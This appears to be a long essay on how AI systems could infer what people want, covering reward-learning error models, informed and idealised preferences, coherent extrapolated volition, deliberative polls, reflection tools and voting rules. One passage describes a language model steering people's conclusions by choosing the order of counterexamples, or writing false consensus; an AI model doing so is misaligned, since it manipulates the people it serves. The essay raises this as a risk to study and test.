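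The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the behaviour best, which excludes cases like the 980-point bonus. Skalse and Abate object that a single best fit is rare in practice, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. However, their own theorems cover only what a learner can guarantee in the worst case and don't show how large its errors usually are. Together, the results suggest that improving the error model tends to help when the possible rewards are few and simple, but that nobody can yet promise a town that a nearly correct model will give nearly correct values.

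*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result for learners that cannot observe everything around them. It divides the error in the inferred reward into a part caused by having too few comparisons and a part caused by the learner's mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. Collecting more comparisons reduces the first part, but the second depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

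### Ranking options without a hidden preference

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid the error model by not looking for a preference behind people's choices. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available. Choosing y over x even once rules out that conclusion, regardless of circumstances such as the time of day or the order of the options.

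Suppose the town's feed offers a resident two kinds of post at a time. In the morning she chooses reporting over friends' posts, and friends' posts over angry ones. Late in the evening she chooses angry posts over the other two kinds, but still chooses reporting over friends' posts.

| Choices that count | What the rule concludes |
|---|---|
| All of them | Reporting is better than friends' posts |
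| Morning choices only | Reporting is best, then friends' posts, then angry posts |
| Late-evening choices only | Angry posts are best, then reporting, then friends' posts |

When all her choices count, the rule gives no ranking between angry posts and anything else. The town learns that it should show her reporting rather than fill her feed with friends' posts, but it doesn't learn whether to show her fewer angry posts. The rule is more cautious than noisy rationality, which would rank angry posts by how often she chose them. It is also more fragile, because one accidental tap in a thousand choices can remove a ranking that the other 999 support.

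Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard suspect choices. With fewer conflicting choices, the rule can rank more options, but the ranking depends on which choices the analyst discards. If the town discards the resident's evening choices because she was tired, reporting ranks first. If it discards her morning choices because she was sitting next to a colleague and wanted to look serious, angry posts rank first. The rule doesn't determine which reason is better, so the town must still decide what counts as a mistake.

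To limit this freedom, Bernheim and Rangel look for evidence that a person misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. These visitors' choices are suspect as evidence of what they want, because they failed to notice the oncoming traffic. The resident who opens an angry post at eleven at night knows what she is opening, so her evening clicks still count under this test, and the test doesn't settle whether the town should show her fewer angry posts.

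## Is there a fact about what people would want on reflection?

The town could ask what a resident would want in her feed if she knew how the angry posts affected her and her neighbours and had thought it over, instead of deciding which of her clicks to count. She hasn't done this thinking, so neither her clicks nor her survey answers record her reflective preference, and somebody else has to imagine it. A system can aim at it only if there is a definite answer to what she would want, as there is to how long a full kettle would take to boil if someone switched it on.

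### Preferences with the facts filled in

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences, shown in his choices and statements, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than A. His informed preference is for A. Harsanyi wants ethics and welfare economics to use informed preferences to define a person's utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the person prefers them. An AI system built on this account would use a corrected version of the person's own ranking of outcomes.

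Harsanyi also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to keep washing one's hands, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. He leaves the case of drug addiction to the addict's own judgement. If an addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and seems serious about it, his informed preference is to quit, even if he keeps giving in. If he carefully reaches the opposite conclusion, his informed preference is to keep using the drug.

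Harsanyi accepts that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) explains what could make a claim about them true. He imagines a version of a person A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons perfectly about how to achieve his ends. Railton then considers what A+ would want himself to want if he were back in A's position. He doesn't use what A+ wants for himself, because A+ has different needs from A. For example, A+ has no use for more information.

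Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. For Railton, ordinary facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus's advice reflects those facts, so there is a fact about what is good for Lonnie whether or not anyone imagines the adviser. On this view, an AI system would use the fully informed person's ranking of the things the actual person could want.

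### Making judgements and principles fit

Reflective equilibrium starts from what a person already thinks. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method for rules of inference. He said that we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave it its name.

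Suppose a resident believes that the feed should show people whatever they choose to read, but also that the town was right to stop showing footage of a fatal crash, although many people clicked on it. She could narrow her principle to exclude posts that hurt identifiable people, or decide that removing the footage was a mistake. When her principles fit her judgements about particular cases, she has reached a narrow equilibrium. In the wide form, which Norman Daniels developed in 1979, she also considers rival principles and background theories, such as what psychologists know about habit, and may revise any of her beliefs so that they all fit together.

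Reflective equilibrium idealises how well a person's beliefs fit together, and its wide form also idealises the range of arguments she has considered. A system would receive principles as well as verdicts, so it could apply the principles to posts it has never seen. The wide form has an advantage, since someone can reach a narrow equilibrium just by making her prejudices consistent.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

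In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies idealisation to all of humanity to give a superintelligent AI a goal. He starts with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together. He illustrates the third condition with Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes maturing together because people change one another's minds,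 and a prediction of each person thinking alone would miss those changes.

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how far to trust such a prediction:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now.

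The AI would act only where many people's volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle. Its first output would be the code humanity would want to run, which might replace the whole procedure. Yudkowsky was already revising his rules about agreement as he finished the essay, and wrote that he might scrap the idea the next year.

### Why follow a view that nobody holds yet?

The case for idealising can be put as an argument:

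1. People disown choices they made out of ignorance. When Fred opens an empty box, he says that he wanted the diamond and not the box.
2. If a person would disown a choice once she knew the facts, the view she would then hold is a better guide for anyone acting on her behalf.
3. Haste, confusion and inconsistency spoil choices in the same way as ignorance.
4. Therefore, anyone acting for her should follow the view she would hold with full information, enough time and consistent beliefs.

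The first two premises are convincing in Fred's case because his aim stays the same. If the diamond is worth 1 to him and he is 70% sure it is in box A, then A is worth 0.7 to him and B 0.3. Once he learns it is in B, A is worth 0 and B 1. Only the probabilities have changed, so his own aim determines the corrected choice. The same goes for Ron, who wants to recover.

The third premise is much harder to defend. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) suspects that idealisation appeals to people partly because they confuse it with this simple correction of means. In one example, a woman prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Her preferences are inconsistent, but learning more about the three cities may not show her which preference to change. Deciding which part of her thinking is mistaken requires a normative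 assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann found that every inference from behaviour requires an assumption of this kind.

### Can one fully informed person compare lives?

Railton's adviser needs vivid knowledge of every life a person could lead. Suppose a woman must choose between the religious community she grew up in and a life in the city. Part of her experience of the community is never having seriously considered leaving. An adviser who knows all the alternatives can't have that experience. If the adviser tries the two lives in turn, the first will affect how the second feels. If the adviser forgets the first before starting the second, she can compare them only through memories or reports, which may leave out what mattered.

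Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes two philosophers who object to relying on fully informed advisers. In 1994, David Sobel called the hope of assessing welfare from a fully informed vantage point "misguided". In 1995, Connie Rosati argued that a person might not recognise her fully informed self's judgements as authoritative. So the person might have no reason to follow the adviser's judgements, even if such an adviser could exist.

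Sobel grants that asking what A+ would want in A's position avoids confusing the adviser's interests with the person's. But Don Loeb, another critic whom Fumagalli quotes, thinks the adviser would be so different from the person that even the adviser's wishes for the person might be irrelevant. Railton says that A+ may be unable to set aside his current desires, and compares this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures. Since asking people about their preferences can also change those preferences, he thinks such disturbances call for caution but do not by themselves justify scepticism.

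These objections matter most for choices between whole ways of life. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to have lived every possible life to recommend water over milk, and a resident can compare two versions of a feed by trying each for a month.

### The same books in a different order

Carlsmith also worries that someone who eventually learns everything may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she learns it. In an invented example, a resident reads three books, each of which makes a persuasive case for one claim:

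- **Betting:** the town was right to remove betting adverts from the feed, although people clicked on them.
- **Politics:** the town would be wrong to remove angry political posts that people click on.
- **Parity:** what is right for betting adverts is right for angry posts.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. The resident accepts a claim if it fits with what she has already accepted, and otherwise rejects it. So she always rejects the claim in the last book she reads.

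| Last book | What she concludes | Betting adverts | Angry posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | The two cases are different | Removed | Kept |
| Politics | The town should remove both | Removed | Removed |
| Betting | The town should keep both | Kept | Kept |

Each row covers two of the six possible reading orders. In every case she has read the same books, followed the same rule and ended up with consistent views. Rereading the books won't change her mind, because the claim she rejected still conflicts with the two she holds.

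Her conclusion may depend on the order because of the rule she uses. A more careful reader would reconsider all three claims at the end and drop the one she found least convincing. She would then reach the same conclusion whatever the order, as long as the order hadn't affected how convincing she found each claim. But someone who has just read about gambling addiction may see compulsion in angry posts, while someone who has just read a history of protest may see citizens paying attention. It is hard to tell whose earlier reading has biased her and whose has helped her understand the next book.

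None of the resident's three possible conclusions supports removing angry posts while bringing back betting adverts, which would go against both the betting claim and the politics claim. So there is a fact about one thing she would reject on reflection, even though there may be no single feed she would choose.

### Who chooses how to idealise?

A designer has to choose a procedure for reflection, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of justifying that choice.

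Requiring full information may not be enough to justify a procedure independently of anyone's attitudes. A person with full information has nothing left to learn about the world, but if facts don't settle what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't settle it either. A mind that held so much information would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why in terms a human would understand. This being may have discovered something precious, or may have lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about. A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may consider it brainwashing before she reads it and an insight afterwards.

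The designer could instead use the procedure the person favours now. But the person may be torn between procedures, or may favour one that fixes her beliefs before she has learned much. If a procedure led her to give up something she cherished, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed.

Idealising a person's values with the procedure she would favour after idealisation is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by using the best voting system. This standard also rules out very little, since someone could brainwash her into caring only about paperclips and being grateful for the brainwashing.

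Carlsmith prefers to think of a person's many possible idealised selves as advisers, and leaves the person to decide which to trust. He concludes that people shouldn't treat an idealised self as an authority whose values they must discover and obey, though he admits that he hasn't fully worked out the alternative. On his view, people can still be mistaken about what to value. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, for example, and such broad agreement would give him a reason to listen. But an AI system that acts on what it predicts a resident would want on reflection has to choose which idealised self to trust, and Carlsmith leaves that choice to her.

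### Asking for less than full information

Fumagalli replies to the critics by lowering the standard. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which people can form with accurate information and careful judgement. He considers theories based on ideal preferences untenable and takes Sobel's and Rosati's objections to apply only to those. (By this standard, Harsanyi's "informed" preferences are close to ideal ones, since they require all the relevant information.)

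Some economists object that we have no reason to think people contain a perfectly rational agent whose preferences an analyst could recover. Fumagalli answers that informed-preference theories set conditions for a preference to count and needn't assume such an agent. An analyst can start with the consistent core of a person's choices and check with factual questions whether she understood her options. He also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed them.

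Where the evidence conflicts, Fumagalli accepts a range instead of a single answer. Suppose the most a resident says she would pay for local reporting varies from £4 to £7 a month, depending on how the town words the question. The town could conclude that the service is worth £3 a month to her but not £8, and leave open whether it is worth £5.

This deals well with the doubts about superhuman advisers. It does less to answer Carlsmith, because someone still has to decide how much information is enough, and Fumagalli allows the standard to vary with the person and the choice. He defends informed preferences partly by saying that satisfying them tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs", but identifying those payoffs requires a prior view of what is good for people. Fumagalli reasonably accepts that judgements about welfare rely on evaluative assumptions, but this means the resident's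 own attitudes don't settle everything.

### Would different people's reflections agree?

If one resident's reflection can end in three places, the reflection of a whole town could end in many more. Yudkowsky does not assume that everyone would reach the same conclusions. He guesses that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people are to agree about it on reflection, and he wants the AI to leave options open where they would disagree.

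Agreement in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He doubts that the AI should encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they already have. If people's volitions were too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing.

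Suppose the residents' reflections split evenly among the three feeds in the table. If the town acted only on what they all agree on, it would rule out the one combination that nobody supports and leave the rest open. This is cautious, but the feed still has to show something in the meantime, and keeping the current setting favours the residents who would have chosen it anyway. The rule is more useful when the town is considering a drastic step that it could simply decide against. For everyday settings, the town needs some way to combine views that still differ after reflection.

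People could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would care about kindness, and that the other 80% would vote for rules that allow cruelty, or would exclude the 20% from future decisions. He doesn't want to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the first version, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. Instead, he suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project. In a 1982 passage that Fumagalli quotes, Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy from the start. Both safeguards rely on a moral judgement that doesn't come from adding up what people would want on reflection.

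### Reflective equilibrium with a language model

A language model could help people do some of this reflection, so that a designer doesn't have to imagine the result. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that models could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium. They can compare principles, produce counterexamples, point out inconsistent judgements and restate a conflict from several perspectives. The resident who wanted people to see whatever they chose might not have noticed that this conflicted with her view of the crash footage until she got a question about it from a model.

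Neuman's main worry is "alignment-induced consensus". Developers may train models to acknowledge every perspective, avoid offence and recommend compromise, and a model might then write a polished reconciliation of views that remain incompatible. Suppose 50 residents conclude that angry posts should go and 50 conclude that they should stay, and the model reports that the town wants "a balanced amount of political content". No resident reached that conclusion, but a system designed to act only where people agree would now act on it. Neuman therefore wants models to represent each position accurately and to give reasons that still hold when the question is framed differently or different people are affected.

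One way to check for this problem is to give the model starting judgements from residents who strongly disagree with each other. If it produced nearly the same principles for all of them, the principles would probably be coming from the model.

A model could also influence people without pushing them towards compromise, by choosing which counterexample to raise next. In the example of the three books, whoever decides which book the resident reads last also decides which claim she rejects. The model would have similar power, and could use it without telling her anything false. Asking her whether she agrees with the result would not reveal the problem, because she would sincerely endorse it. The town could instead have the model raise the same points in a random order with each resident, then check whether the order affected their conclusions.

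## What changes when people are actually asked to reflect?

The town could give a resident time and information, ask her to reconsider her answer, and see whether it changes, rather than guess what she would want on reflection. Researchers have done this with students choosing lotteries, citizens discussing policy and people watching short videos. Answers often change, but new information is only one possible reason. People might also go along with their group, follow a hint from the moderator, or try to look consistent. A before-and-after survey can't separate these influences, so researchers need a second group that goes through the same process with one element removed.

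### Showing people their own inconsistencies

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first showed participants six principles of rational choice, such as transitivity, and asked whether they wanted to adopt each one, letting it determine a choice for them, or choose for themselves. On average, about 85% adopted each principle. Participants then chose between lotteries that had often led people to break the principles in earlier experiments. People who had adopted a principle broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

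Finally, participants saw each conflict between a principle they had adopted and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the principle, do both, or change nothing. Any answer, original or revised, could determine their pay.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each principle, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% of participants adopted these rules. Including them helps to show how often people change their choices just to obey a rule, even an unreasonable one. A later online study with 500 people repeated the test for one principle, independence, which people break when they switch from the $30 to the $40 in the lotteries described earlier.

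| Rule that people had adopted and then broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Changed neither | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard principles (laboratory) | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites (laboratory) | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

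In the laboratory, people were much more likely to change their choices to fit a standard principle than to fit its opposite, so a wish to obey rules can't explain the whole result. But online participants changed their choices to fit the independence principle no more often than to fit its opposite. They may have paid less attention, and those who scored lower on questions about the instructions were more likely to adopt the opposite rule. Even so, the online revisions are weak evidence that people considered their original choices mistaken.

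People may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design favoured the principles. The silly rules may have made the standard rules look better by comparison, and participants saw no reason why anyone might want to break the standard rules. They ran a modified version with 237 people in Bonn. They dropped the silly rules, let everyone revise every answer, and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they might miss.

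In one of their pairs of lotteries, the same random number determines what both pay. The first lottery has a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The second has the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9. The first has slightly better odds, so a standard principle called dominance requires choosing it. But there is a 20% chance that the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to miss out that way has a reason to pick the second.

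Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the principle and changing her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the principle and still breaking it. Of the violations that fell clearly into one of these groups, about 70% were intentional.

Much of the difference from the earlier result comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had adopted a principle before breaking it. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each principle, including from 45% to 13% for dominance. People who accept a principle often treat their violations as mistakes, but many people don't accept these principles.

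"Intentional" may also be too strong a word for some of these violations. In about 71% of them, the person had declined the principle at the start and never changed that choice. She may have held a firm view, or she may have clicked through the revision screens without reconsidering.

Another comparison would be to show people their old choices again without mentioning any principle. Herweg and colleagues cite several experiments that did this and found that, overall, people's choices moved closer to expected utility theory. A second look therefore seems to have some effect even when nobody points out a conflict.

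The town could use the same method with the resident who thinks people should see whatever they choose but also supports removing the crash footage. The town should let her revise either view or neither. It should also show some residents an implausible principle to find out how many accept it.

### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll measures what a sample of citizens think before and after they discuss an issue. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other. James Fishkin of Stanford University, who developed the method, ran the first one in 1994 in Britain.

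Opinions can change substantially. The newspaper column *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes a 2019 event that brought 523 Americans to Dallas. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that most divided the parties.

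Fishkin attributes the change among Republicans partly to information. Many had worried that undocumented immigrants didn't pay taxes, then heard evidence that they do. But the participants had also spent days talking politely with people who disagreed with them, which could have made a harsh answer feel awkward. Both influences would push opinions in the same direction. If another group had read the briefing materials at home without meeting anyone, the difference between the two groups would show what the meeting added.

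*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll about AI that Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions.

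| Thought AI has a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These figures show only the participants' changes. To estimate the effect of the event, researchers subtract the control group's change over the same period. For example, if good news about AI had raised the share in the American control group by 2 points, the event would account for 2.6 points of the participants' 4.6-point rise.

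This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the event. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may already have been warming to them faster than people who only completed surveys. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education and concluded that the results apply to each country's population, but weighting by these traits can't correct for differences in interest.

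Even a perfect control group would show only the effect of the event as a whole. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. Some people probably tried a chatbot because of the event, and that may have improved their opinion of AI more than the discussions did.

A human moderator's influence is less of a worry here because software ran the small groups. It managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet participants and intervened when people were uncivil. But the briefing materials gave everyone the same arguments for and against each proposal, so any slant would have affected every group. An advisory committee vetted the materials, but a stronger check would be to randomly assign groups to materials by different writers and compare the results.

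More recent polls use similar designs. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. With only 52 participants, percentages for the Colorado group have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the poll could clearly detect only large changes in opinion there.

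The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to the lab's summary, *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to these too if the agent had safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action. The discussion may have helped participants discover a condition that made both sides more comfortable. A survey offering only "allow" and "forbid" would miss that condition, even if it were repeated after the discussion to measure how answers changed.

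Averages can also hide how individual views changed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deliberation that moves everyone in parallel and deliberation that reshuffles who agrees with whom. Suppose three residents rate angry posts at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings become 4, 7 and 10, the average rises from 5 to 7 and their order stays the same. If the ratings become 8, 9 and 4, the average also rises to 7, but the resident who liked angry posts most now likes them least. The first pattern could come from a slanted briefing that pushed everyone equally, or from a fact that mattered equally to everyone. The second suggests that the residents responded to different things.

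### Reflecting with a chatbot

One way to test for social pressure is to have people discuss a topic with an AI instead of with other people. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which more than 4,000 Americans each discussed a topic from an earlier deliberative poll with one of six AI models. A control group chatted with a model about travel, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing the topic from the effect of talking to an AI.

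The political conversations changed people's views compared with the travel conversations, and the changes tended to resemble those in the deliberative polls. The AI conversations had no fellow participants, so peer pressure can't have caused these changes. This makes it more plausible that arguments and information also caused some of the changes in the polls. But the polls and the AI conversations could still share a slant, because the models may have learned from the same kinds of sources that experts use to write briefing materials.

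A chatbot can also help people prepare for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to one of three conditions. Before the discussion, some reflected with a chatbot instructed not to steer them, some reflected alone, and some did not reflect. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality than groups that hadn't reflected, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone.

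The group that reflected alone also had a chance to think, so the 0.27 difference must come from something about the chatbot, such as its questions. Apparently, just asking people to reflect did little. But the index measures qualities such as how well people justify their views and how much they respect counterarguments. People could improve on all of these without changing their opinions, or could use the time with the chatbot to prepare a better defence of them.

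The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, gives AI a larger role. Each member of a group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model then drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these rankings to choose a statement, the members criticise it, and the first model revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants tended to prefer these statements to ones written by human mediators, and groups were often less divided afterwards.

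But members respond to a draft instead of arguing with each other, so someone who would have changed her mind after hearing a neighbour's story may never hear it. Searching for statements people will endorse can also favour vague wording, which could produce the polished reconciliations that worry Neuman. The town could test for vagueness by asking each member which posts the statement would remove. To find out whether the AI's wording had changed people's views, it could show other groups only the members' original opinions and compare how much each group's views shifted.

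### Turning reflection into a reward function

An AI system can make little use of people's reflection unless it can apply the results to new cases. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that turns a conversation into a personal reward model. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple simulation where agents pick apples in orchards with different owners.

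The system shows a person several different examples of an agent's behaviour, and she explains which are respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider. If she has mentioned only whether the agent takes other people's apples, it might suggest that she also consider rubbish. She accepts or rejects each suggestion and can revise her earlier answers.

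Next, the system looks for an example that it finds hard to judge. It measures its uncertainty with this formula:

Uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The model's uncertainty is 0.9 if it gives the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 if it gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The person explains her judgement of the example with the highest uncertainty, and a language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

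A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas for self-driving cars. In both studies, participants labelled 50 new cases after the conversation. The system predicted these labels 9% to 12% more accurately than a version that chose examples in the same way but without the reflective conversation.

That comparison shows that the conversation helps the system predict people's judgements, but not that reflection improved those judgements. The conversation also gives the model more text, and an equally long explanation without any suggestions might have helped just as much. And because people labelled the cases after the conversation, someone who had just said that rubbish matters might have chosen labels to stay consistent with that. Asking half the participants to label the cases first, and everyone to label them again a month later, would show whether the conversation changed their judgements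 and whether the change lasted.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed the moral graph in 2024 as a way to collect people's values instead of their verdicts. A chatbot asks someone how an AI should respond in a difficult situation, such as when a user wants advice about an abortion. It then keeps asking what she would pay attention to in order to handle the situation well. In the town's case, a resident might start with "remove the angry posts" and end with "notice whether a post tells people something they can act on". The chatbot writes this up as a value and checks the wording with her.

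Participants then see pairs of values, each with a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. They say whether that person has become wiser about that kind of situation. Each "yes" adds a link from the first value to the second, and values with many links leading to them count as the wisest for that situation. In a trial with about 500 Americans, 89% considered the resulting graph fair.

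A value in this form includes the reason behind a preference, which a ranking of preferences leaves out. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that a ranking can't show whether a change in someone's values is one they would endorse on reflection or one caused by manipulation. They want models of value that can, but acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

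The "wiser than" judgements also depend on how the language model writes the stories. A well-written account of someone learning to consider her neighbours' feelings could make almost any earlier value look shallow. Researchers could test this by reversing the order of the values in the story for half the participants. If most people in both groups said the person had become wiser, they would be responding more to the idea of personal growth than to the values.

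### Reminders in the feed

A single conversation may not have much effect on someone who opens a video app twenty times a day. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) therefore built a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension might suggest a preference to avoid such clips. If they have asked for science facts and a clip about human culture comes up, it asks whether the clip counts. The extension also steers their feed by simulating views and other signals of interest, and by adding and removing videos directly.

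In a ten-day study, 15 people used either Compass or a version that left them to set their preferences and start the steering themselves.

| | Compass | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

People who had to take the initiative almost never revised their preferences, and some forgot that the extension existed. If a system relies on users to correct it, those who don't complain may just never have thought about their preferences.

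The better feeds are a less direct result of reflection. Barua and colleagues attribute them largely to the automatic steering, which people using the comparison version rarely started. Giving a third group the automatic steering without the prompts would show how much reflection added. The increase in watch time also came mostly from what the feed contained. With Compass, wanted videos made up about half the feed and somewhat more than half the watch time, so people favored them only slightly beyond their share of the feed.

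Compass users faced no group pressure, but the software did suggest preferences to them. Someone who accepts "avoid video games" may have recognised a habit she regrets, or may have agreed because the message implied that she should regret it. The extension could check by occasionally suggesting that she see more of the same clips. If she tended to accept both suggestions, her agreement would be weak evidence of what she wants.

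### From a few people to everyone else

Few people will spend a weekend discussing chatbots. Of roughly 16,300 people interviewed for the Meta forum, about a third expressed interest, and fewer than one in ten took part in the discussions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2004 proposal for a "Deliberation Day", when a whole country would meet in small groups before an election, and considers whether AI-assisted moderators could make large-scale participation more realistic. Until then, a system that uses reflective preferences has to estimate them for most people.

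In the town's invented figures, 51 of the 100 residents rank angry posts first in the survey, and 20 of them move local reporting to the top after discussion. Suppose the town can afford discussions for only 20 residents chosen at random. About ten of them will have ranked angry posts first, and perhaps four of the ten will switch. The town's best estimate would then be that 40% of the 51, or about 20 residents, would switch. But with only ten people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, or from 6 residents to 38. The estimate would also be biased if the people who accept the invitation are more open to changing their minds than those who decline.

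Even a precise estimate for the group wouldn't show which residents would switch. Suppose the town later gave each resident her own feed, and knew only that 40% of the 51 residents who rank angry posts first would change their minds. Leaving all 51 feeds as they are would be wrong for 20 residents, and changing them all would be wrong for 31. The town could use clicks and survey answers to predict who would switch, but it could check those predictions only against people who had taken part in a discussion.

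*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the think tank Demos, describes a trial in the London borough of Camden in which more than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. A group of 41, randomly selected to reflect the borough's population, then discussed the subject over three online sessions. The group's ideas go back to the wider population for comment before it reaches its final conclusions. Most of those who respond won't have heard the discussion, so if they reject an idea, they may have a good reason that the group overlooked, or they may be missing the information that persuaded the group.

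## How can many people's differing preferences be combined?

Even if the town learned what all 100 residents would want after discussion, it would still need a rule for turning their rankings into one setting for the feed. It could look for a majority winner, which beats every other option in head-to-head votes. Or it could use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. With three kinds of post, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

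The table shows how angry political posts (A), local reporting (R) and friends' posts (F) do under each rule.

| Evidence | A against R | Majority winner | Borda points for A, R, F | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 81 to 19 | A | 162, 119, 19 | A |
| Survey | 51 to 49 | A | 102, 149, 49 | R |
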